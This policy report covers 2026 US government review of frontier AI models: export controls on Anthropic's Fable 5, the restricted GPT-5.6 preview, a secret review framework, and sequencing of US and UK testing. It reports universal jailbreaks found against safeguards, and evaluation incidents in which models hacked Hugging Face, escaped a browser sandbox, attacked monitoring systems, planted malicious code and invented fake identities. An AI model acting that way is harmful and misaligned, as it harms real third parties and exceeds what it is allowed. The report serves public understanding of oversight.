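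On balance, the evidence suggests the order came more from distrust of Anthropic than from a plan to win the older dispute. Officials who already thought Anthropic was careless about access had little patience when Amodei told them the problem was minor. The distinction may not matter much to other developers. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

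### What the consultation was worth

Anthropic had given officials access and notice, and perhaps obtained their approval, but Fable 5 stayed on the market for only three days. The consultation did not require officials to share Amazon's findings with Anthropic, wait for CAISI to assess them, or choose a narrower remedy than a worldwide restriction.

Within days of the launch, an outside company made the finding that led to the order. Official testers may have missed the technique during their weeks of work, or they may have known that narrow jailbreaks existed, as Anthropic had said at the launch, and considered them tolerable. CAISI later praised the original safeguards, which is consistent with its staff having found them acceptable. If so, the weakness was in how the government used its own testing, because the officials who decided on the order either did not know CAISI's view or gave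 it little weight.

Kessler testified to the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled such assessments, according to S&P Global. He did not explain how a CAISI assessment could have supported the order if CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

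Representative Ami Bera asked at the same hearing whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers who don't follow the process in the June executive order now know that his office has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. His office had used that power to shut down Fable 5, and he was now publicly linking it to a review that the order calls voluntary.

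## The request to limit GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, when the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 on June 12. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. No official is known to have invoked a legal power. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House had objected to wider access to Mythos Preview in April, but by then Anthropic had already announced that model and chosen to limit it.

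### A month of previews, then a request

By June 26 OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. These talks began before the order against Anthropic, so the order can't explain why OpenAI consulted the government, though it may explain how the consultation ended.

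The request came from two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Neither office can stop a company from releasing a model. But on June 24, Altman also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the export controls on Anthropic 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the call as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without the agencies' approval.

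The stated reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" hacking ability. The published evidence partly supports this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at the general release, reported two outside evaluations. UK AISI found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular, a private security lab, rated Sol's hacking ability as equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's.

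The restriction also covered the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, Luna scored below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released. Concern about a jump in hacking ability does not seem to explain by itself why officials needed to hold back Luna.

### Who chose the first users

In a mild public statement, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means officials received a list of the partners.

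Altman made a stronger claim in a memo to his staff, reported by The Information, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants, and that OpenAI had not expected it to insist on approving each one. Tom's Hardware went further, describing the customers as handpicked by the government.

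The account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reconciles most of these versions. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback, so the company apparently proposed the customers and officials could object to them. Altman's memo is the best evidence that an objection would have been decisive, because he knew the arrangement and had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. OpenAI had reason to use softer words in its public statement, which had to reassure customers and avoid offending the White House.

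OpenAI did not publish the list, and none of these reports names a company that officials rejected. Without a known rejection, outsiders can't tell whether the government examined each name or simply accepted the list. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform, which rents out AI models, would be one way for the 20 partners to get access.

Some private companies seem to have used GPT-5.6 before these partners did, and before officials began deciding who should have it. When the model went on general release, the head of one software company wrote that he had been testing it for months. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that another, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, complained about the period after "we lost access to 5.6". Browne did not say why. The reason may have been the government's request or the end of an early trial.

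On the day the preview began, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a list of organizations. A bank therefore needed the government's agreement to get on the list for either model, even though the government had restricted Mythos 5 by legal order and had only requested limits on GPT-5.6.

### Clearance and a delay of 13 days

In its statement of June 26, OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, security workers and foreign partners. It agreed to a "short-term step" because it considered this the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Altman had hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

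CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". That night the company announced that all three models would launch on July 9.

A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the June executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported insistence on approval, or with OpenAI's understanding that officials supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. When an interviewer for CNBC (2026) asked Altman what had happened in the "government approval process", he called it productive and did not correct her wording.

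The limited preview lasted 13 days, from June 26 to July 9. This equals the delay only if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, so some of the 13 days might have passed anyway. The delay could also be longer than 13 days if the talks had already pushed back the launch. OpenAI has not published its original plan.

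Thirteen days matters in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks, though it is short compared with the life of most products. It was not much shorter than the 18 days the export order was in force.

### What the testing found

In the CNBC interview, Altman gave the clearest account of the government's influence. He said officials "would test and find things", and OpenAI would either fix the problem or argue that the behavior was desirable. He praised the government's technical ability and said the company "made many changes through the process". Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, noted that he did not detail the changes.

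His statement is direct evidence that the consultation changed the product. The record contains no such evidence for the 2024 tests or for Fable 5 before its launch. But he was promoting the model on the day of its release, and an account of tough government testing made it sound safer. He also did not say which changes came before the preview and which came during the 13 days.

OpenAI published a system card when the preview began and another at the general release, so readers can look for the changes by comparing them. Two differences stand out.

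First, the July card's list of main points includes the claim that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The corresponding list in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) does not include this. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, perhaps at CAISI's urging. But the comparison is with older models, so the safeguards may already have been this tight on June 26.

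The second difference is in the share of dangerous hacking content that the monitoring system caught in OpenAI's own evaluation set, which was 81.6% according to the June card and 80.6% according to the July card. The safeguards did not improve on this measure, although OpenAI may have changed the test or strengthened other layers.

OpenAI's automated attacks found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. The company added protections and the rate fell to zero. This is the best-documented fix in the two cards, but it did not result from the delay, since the June card already reports it. Four private firms had also been attacking the safeguards since June 3, three weeks before the request, and OpenAI says that before the general release it addressed everything they found.

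OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 includes none of CAISI's findings, although the card for GPT-5.5 had a section on CAISI's evaluation of that model's hacking ability. This may be because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. As a result, the public knows less about the American tests that preceded this release than about the British ones.

UK AISI tested the model's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

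Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that reviews suspicious conversations and immediately see how the classifiers labeled each attempt. But GPT-5.6 went on general release after a government institute had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, whereas the government shut down Fable 5 over what Anthropic considered a narrow one.

Officials could defend treating the two models differently if they thought Fable 5 was much more dangerous without its safeguards, or if CAISI's unpublished results were better than the British ones. They have published neither argument. On the available evidence, the severity of the jailbreaks does not explain why one model went offline and the other went on sale. OpenAI's willingness to wait and to keep its experts in Washington may have mattered more.

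### The case for governing by threat

Officials often get companies to do what they want without issuing an order, and some scholars think this can be good policy. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu defended warning letters, public statements and private meetings in which an agency tells an industry what it expects and implies that it may act if companies do not comply. Critics see these methods as a way around formal rulemaking procedures, but Wu argued that they can be the best choice when an industry is changing quickly and its future is very uncertain.

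According to this argument, an agency that writes a binding rule too early may misjudge the technology, and the rule may then be slow to correct. If the agency waits for better information, companies may build their businesses around a harmful practice that becomes hard to undo. A threat lets the agency influence conduct now and change its mind later.

The GPT-5.6 request fits much of this description. Hacking ability was improving quickly, and the government's classified tests were not due until August. Officials had no settled standard to write into a rule. They obtained a temporary restriction, ran more tests and let the restriction end after 13 days, whereas a hastily written licensing law might have lasted for years.

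But a threat can guide an industry only if companies know what the agency wants. OpenAI was surprised that it needed approval for each customer, and other developers learned of the arrangement mainly from leaks. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), described confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge, because the White House had made this request but the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic.

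Companies also need a way to resist informal pressure. In principle, a company that thinks an agency is bluffing can refuse, force it to act formally and then challenge that action in court. But Anthropic's experience suggested that even a company that eventually won could lose many customers to competitors in the meantime.

### When the law treats pressure as coercion

The Supreme Court set a limit on informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books,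 and several publishers sued.

The state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court disagreed because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers, and it held that the system was unconstitutional censorship. It did not rule out private consultation that is genuinely meant to help a distributor obey the law. That exception would fit the GPT-5.6 talks poorly because no law yet set a standard for OpenAI to meet.

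*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's in a meeting that she would overlook unrelated violations if it helped her weaken gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that Vullo's conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress its speech.

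The Court discussed four considerations that help separate persuasion from coercion. None of them is decisive alone.

| Consideration | *Vullo*, as alleged | GPT-5.6, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | A private offer to overlook violations in return for help | A request from two White House offices, and a call from Lutnick that sources describe differently |
| The official's power | Vullo could investigate and penalize insurers | The White House offices had none over releases; Lutnick's department had just used export controls |
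| How the recipient understood it | Lloyd's agreed to reduce its business with the group | OpenAI complied, and Altman told staff the government was approving customers |
| Any mention of consequences | The offer implied penalties for refusing | None reported |

The last row is the weakest part of the case that OpenAI faced coercion. Still, officials may not have needed to mention consequences to a company that had just watched its main rival suffer them. Whether the request was coercive depends heavily on Lutnick's exact words in the call. If he only asked whether the agencies had finished testing, the request looks like persuasion, but if he warned Altman not to release the model without approval, it comes close to an order, because he had a power available and had shown that he would use it.

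Both cases concern speech, so OpenAI would first have to convince a court that releasing a model is a form of speech. Even then, *Vullo* might not apply, because it forbids threats meant to suppress disfavored views. Officials were worried about hacking and had no reported objection to any opinion GPT-5.6 might express. A court could therefore accept that OpenAI felt coerced and still find no First Amendment violation.

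The cases are more useful for explaining how coercion works. They show that polite wording does not make a demand voluntary, and that an official without direct power can coerce by relying on someone else's, as the Rhode Island commission relied on the prosecutor's. The White House offices could have benefited from Lutnick's power in the same way.

In cases that don't involve speech, the legality of a government threat depends largely on whether the threatened action would be lawful. Regulators can generally warn a company that they will enforce a valid rule. But lawyers doubt that export law covers a model that customers use over the internet. If they are right, the implied threat against OpenAI relied on a power the government did not have.

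In the two speech cases, the publishers sued after a distributor had complied, and the gun group sued after the insurers had. The companies that complied did not sue, and OpenAI likewise had little reason to go to court over a delay that was nearly over. The customers it had to turn away might have had more reason to sue, but they would have needed a legal right of their own to the model.

### Fear or agreement

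OpenAI may have complied out of fear, since Lutnick called while Fable 5 was still offline. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, had the export order in mind when he warned against hanging a "Sword of Damocles" over every AI lab.

OpenAI's own explanation also supports this reading. The company justified the restriction as the best route to a general release, which makes sense only if it thought that refusing the request would put that release at risk. It did not claim that keeping the model from most customers made them safer, and it said the opposite about security workers.

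There is also good evidence that OpenAI agreed with the request. It had brought GPT-5.6 to officials before the Anthropic order, and it already gave its more permissive cybersecurity models only to vetted users. In its June statement, OpenAI cited uncertainty about how people might misuse GPT-5.6 as a reason for a phased release. The British jailbreaks show that the safeguards needed more work. Altman described arguing with officials over particular findings, which suggests that OpenAI was not too frightened to object, although he said this after the government had stopped objecting to the launch.

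Altman also sounded more positive about the process once it was over. In June he had told staff that customer-by-customer approval was not OpenAI's preferred long-term model. On July 9 he told CNBC that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair, quick", and he expected the next round to be smoother. The quality of the testing may have persuaded him, but he also needed the same officials to cooperate when OpenAI finished its next model.

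The two readings may explain different parts of what happened. OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release and had its own reasons to do so, but it did not expect a limit of about 20 customers, each needing government approval. Concern about the model's abilities could easily have led to a phased launch without any threat. The strict terms are harder to explain without a threat, because OpenAI publicly said it disliked them but accepted them anyway.

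## The unpublished review framework and the releases after it, August to December 2026

When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June, they had no written procedure for reviewing a model. The June executive order gave them until August 1 to produce one. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that a White House official said on August 3 that this "voluntary framework" was "complete by the deadline". It also reported that the White House would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who knew about one day of White House meetings.

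### The draft and the August 4 meetings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Axios did not report what they said or whether officials changed anything in response. The White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

White House and industry staff went over the finished framework on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. There was more than one meeting that day, so the accounts may both be right.

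Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini was less sure that the document was final, because her sources called it a draft and attendees had talked about another event.

### What is official and what leaked

The leaked details come mainly from several people who described the meetings to Axios. The table separates these details from the government's own statements.

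| Point | Official or leaked |
|---|---|
| Officials finished the framework by August 1 | Official: statement by a White House official |
| The government may have access for up to 30 days, and the tests that decide coverage are classified | Official: text of the June order |
| A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks | Leaked |
| The review excludes open models, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Leaked |
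| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Leaked |
| "Employees" have only limited access to a model during the review | Leaked |
| Officials from several offices take part, with no single agency in charge | Leaked |
| Companies should submit models as close to public release as possible | Leaked: advice to companies on August 4 |

The exclusion of open models has the most evidence behind it. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarizes an account from four people familiar with the discussions, three of whom said the government would review closed models. Some of these people may also have been Axios' sources, so the two accounts may not be independent.

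### A threshold open to negotiation

The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", according to both Axios and Nolan. The NSA may have set an exact threshold in its classified tests, in which case only the unclassified text is vague. But officials share that threshold with developers only "as appropriate", and a company that doesn't know it has to ask whether its model qualifies and then argue about the answer. The company could claim that its model only matches products already on sale, and officials could reply that it leads on one important test. Without a clear definition, the outcome depends on how much each side needs the other's goodwill.

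The leaked definition covers more kinds of risk than the order, whose classified tests measure only hacking. "National security risks" could also include helping someone make a biological weapon. But the definition may cover too few models, because "state of the art" is a relative standard. Once the leading models improve, a new model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would no longer be state of the art, though it would be just as useful to a criminal. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the review.

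In late August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. In June, by contrast, Trump's adviser David Sacks had promised that the review would cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability, not routine updates. Because the framework's terms are undefined, it is compatible with both positions.

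### Why leaving out open models matters

Developers of open models publish the model weights, so anyone can download a model, run it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the major developers of closed models, while Meta and Nvidia work on open ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

If the purpose is to catch dangerous models before release, excluding open models is hard to justify. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, add a classifier and watch for misuse. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded, so a review before release is the last chance to prevent harm. The reported text protects open models "once they've been released", which might leave officials free to ask to review them beforehand, though no such request is known.

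There are practical arguments for excluding open models. The ones that most worry the US government come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which a voluntary American review would be unlikely to reach. Some observers told Nolan that the exclusion could help American companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

But some open developers fear that the exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model. The legitimacy effect can put companies that can't take part in a review at a disadvantage, even when the review is not binding.

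The administration has not explained the exclusion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff took part in the August 4 meetings. It also reports that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The article does not report what he asked for.

### Storage, logs and limits on staff

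Secure storage and access logs mainly protect the developer. They would help to prevent anyone from copying its most valuable product and to trace any leak. These protections may make companies more willing to take part and to give testers versions of their models without safeguards.

The order left open whether officials get a copy of the weights, and the leaks don't settle it. With a copy, testers can work without the developer watching. If the models stay on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see what the testers try and could cut off their access.

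The limit on "employees" is even less clear. Nolan took it to mean that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while the government examines it. That would be a significant control, because companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models, including an unreleased one, had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Restricting staff use would reduce such risks during the review, but it would also slow down the people who have to fix any problems the testers find.

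The phrase could also refer to government employees. The order required officials to write rules on confidentiality and insider risk for the government's access, and a limit on how many officials can use a model would fit that requirement. On this reading, the rule would protect trade secrets, place no limit on internal use, and leave fewer officials to test the model.

Involving several offices in the review brings in more expertise, but a developer may not know whose approval is final. OpenAI had this problem in June, when two White House offices made the request and Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant agency to approve the model.

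### What late submission does to the review

Telling companies to submit models close to release makes technical sense, because testers can then attack the safeguards that the public version will have. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that lacked protections planned for the public version, so their results were only a rough guide to the product customers received.

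A review in the last month before release leaves the developer little time to change anything. The developer can add or retrain a filter fairly quickly, as Anthropic did with its new classifier during the 18 days of the export order, but removing an ability that the model acquired in training is much harder. Such a review can therefore lead to better filters, a smaller group of users or a later launch, but probably not a substantially different model. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 began about three months before GPT-5 came out, which left time for repeated rounds of attack and repair.

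Postponing a launch is also expensive once a company has chosen a date. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. If OpenAI had planned the open launch for that day, the government delayed it by the full 13 days of the preview.

The advice also fits poorly with the order, which places the 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. A company that waits until shortly before its public launch may already have given the model to banks and software firms, and officials would lose the head start the order offers them.

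### The case for secrecy, and who it hurts

Asked why the White House would not publish an unclassified document, the official told Axios that it would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The official thus claimed a right to withhold the framework but gave no reason for withholding it. The order requires secrecy for the tests but does not classify the framework. Forlini could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding input from outside experts, or acting for some other reason.

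Some parts of the framework may deserve to stay secret. For example, a description of how officials store models could help a thief. Publishing the definition of a covered model, or which office a developer should call, seems less likely to help an enemy.

Smaller developers complain that they cannot read rules that a few large companies helped write. Axios wrote that companies without an invitation "remain in the dark". The framework probably doesn't cover these smaller developers yet, but a growing company needs to know when it will, so that it can set aside a month before a launch and prepare for the security requirements. It also can't tell whether the rules give its larger competitors an advantage. Some smaller companies were present on August 4, which weakens the complaint, but it still applies to those that weren't there.

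Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that people outside the process "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", as quoted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Even a company that passed honestly could not prove to its customers that the tests were good.

Secrecy matters most in the choice of trusted partners, because early access to a strong model is valuable. The framework should settle who is eligible, but Axios could not learn whether foreign governments are. The White House reportedly does more than collaborate on these choices. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program. CNBC relied on two people familiar with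 the matter. The White House says participation is voluntary.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this. It argues that nobody outside would find out, which is true as long as the lists of who gets access and the criteria for them stay private.

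### American tests before British ones

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported on September 24 that the request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

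A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies" and said the White House had followed this policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in June and those of GPT-5.6 before its general release in July. These earlier cases fit the official's description only if British testers could start once the Americans had finished, or at least begun. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, the day the model came out, also lists UK AISI evaluations.

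*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by September 10 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations without giving it to UK AISI for testing, and that this caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic. When it announced the model, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

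Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the American request. But Anthropic may have had its own reasons. During UK AISI's cyber tests in July, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

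The restriction to American organizations does not by itself explain the decision. As Ticong points out, Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a US review, and UK AISI could still test it. The July incident and the White House request are both plausible explanations. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

ONCD has no legal power over either company, so this was a request, and no report mentions a threat. But Anthropic would have remembered that in June the Commerce Department had prohibited it from giving Fable 5 to any foreign national without a license, and British testers are foreign nationals.

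Kelly connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies released on September 22. After that date, the British institute could use the public versions like any other customer. It would still need the companies' help to get versions without safeguards, and it had lost the chance to report problems before the launch.

The order of testing matters more because companies are supposed to submit their models when they are nearly finished. If US agencies use all the time left before release, the British institute can't test the model before then, even if nobody has forbidden it to. Outsiders would also lose information, because British reports had become their main source of government test results after CAISI stopped publishing its own.

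UK AISI has not lost access to OpenAI's models altogether. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers don't get such versions, so OpenAI must have cooperated. Both models broke into a simulated company network that its designers had secured without deliberately leaving a way in. The summary does not mention whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17. If it did, the September request delayed British testing without preventing it.

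### GPT-6 Astra and the delays that companies chose

If the framework covers any model, it should cover GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, designated it the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. During OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

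OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It attributed the delay to its own policy and to lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The post does not mention any government review, but American agencies probably did test Astra, because OpenAI had promised in June to give the government early access to covered models. At launch the company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

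British testing also gave a different view of Astra than OpenAI's did. OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. UK AISI found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra created fake identities and targeted simulated open-source projects. The two tests measured different behavior, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's would have had too favorable an impression of Astra.

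Later that month, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether after the model fell short on safety (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). There is no public evidence that officials asked for this.

### Government testing of the autumn's releases

Google had given the government access to a smaller specialist model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July, according to Forlini. The table covers the main releases after the framework, along with the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra. "Unknown" means that no test is on the public record. Officials may still have tested the model, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have standing agreements with CAISI. The dates for GPT-6.1 Terra and the GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

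| Model and release date | US government testing | UK AISI testing | Length of testing | Reported effect of government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Unknown | Yes, by release day | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI attributed its delay to its own policy |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September 10 | Unknown | None before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22 | Requested by the White House; completion unknown | Reportedly withheld pending US tests | Unknown | Unknown |
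| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | Requested by the White House; completion unknown | Reportedly withheld pending US tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withdrawn in September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI withdrew it on safety grounds |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 26 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 models, autumn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
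| Claude Fable 5.2, autumn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Unknown | Yes; whether before release is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Secrecy about the classified tests can't explain all of these gaps. A company or an agency could disclose that a test took place, and how long it lasted, without revealing the questions. SecureBio, a private organization that studies biological risks, disclosed the dates of its testing in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26, 22 days before the release, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13.

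SecureBio also reported that, with the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection. This shows that three weeks can be enough to find and repair a weakness in a model's refusals, so a late government review could still improve a product if the developer were willing to cooperate.

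## What the public, Congress and the courts can find out

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Journalists, campaigners and members of Congress have since tried to learn more about the reviews, and the most informative document they have obtained lists records that the government refuses to release.

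### The halt to CAISI's reports

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s account. CAISI continued testing models, including GPT-5.6 that summer, but no longer published its findings.

The text of the instruction is not public, so its scope is uncertain. Tillipman, citing the *Journal*, said it was in effect while officials implemented the June order. They finished the framework by the August deadline, but in November the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, still reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

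That description is too broad, because NIST's list of the center's publications has several items from after June. They include guidance on handling incidents during AI training, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. None of them is an evaluation of an American model, so in practice the halt seems to apply to American models.

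The halt may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. The evaluations of named models that NIST lists from the year before the halt were also of Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek's. CAISI's detailed public reports on unreleased American models date from 2024. By 2026, the public learned of CAISI's results on such models mainly from the developers' system cards, and the card for GPT-5.6 included no CAISI results.

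In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) also wrote to the department that CAISI had reportedly dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its reports on Chinese models, although under the administration's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study the subject and publish "as appropriate".

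The assessments CAISI still publishes are fairly detailed. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, on NIST's website, shows in how many test tasks each model reached each stage of building a working software exploit. The assessment of GLM-5.2, which NIST (2026) released on July 17, charts the abilities of leading Chinese and American models over time, with error margins and an appendix on methods. CAISI is therefore still willing to publish comparisons that include American models, at least when a Chinese model is the main subject.

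### The request for the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, sent FOIA requests to ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury.

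Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the full text of the voluntary framework, the legal authority behind it, and the names of the companies taking part or invited. It also asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the June order.

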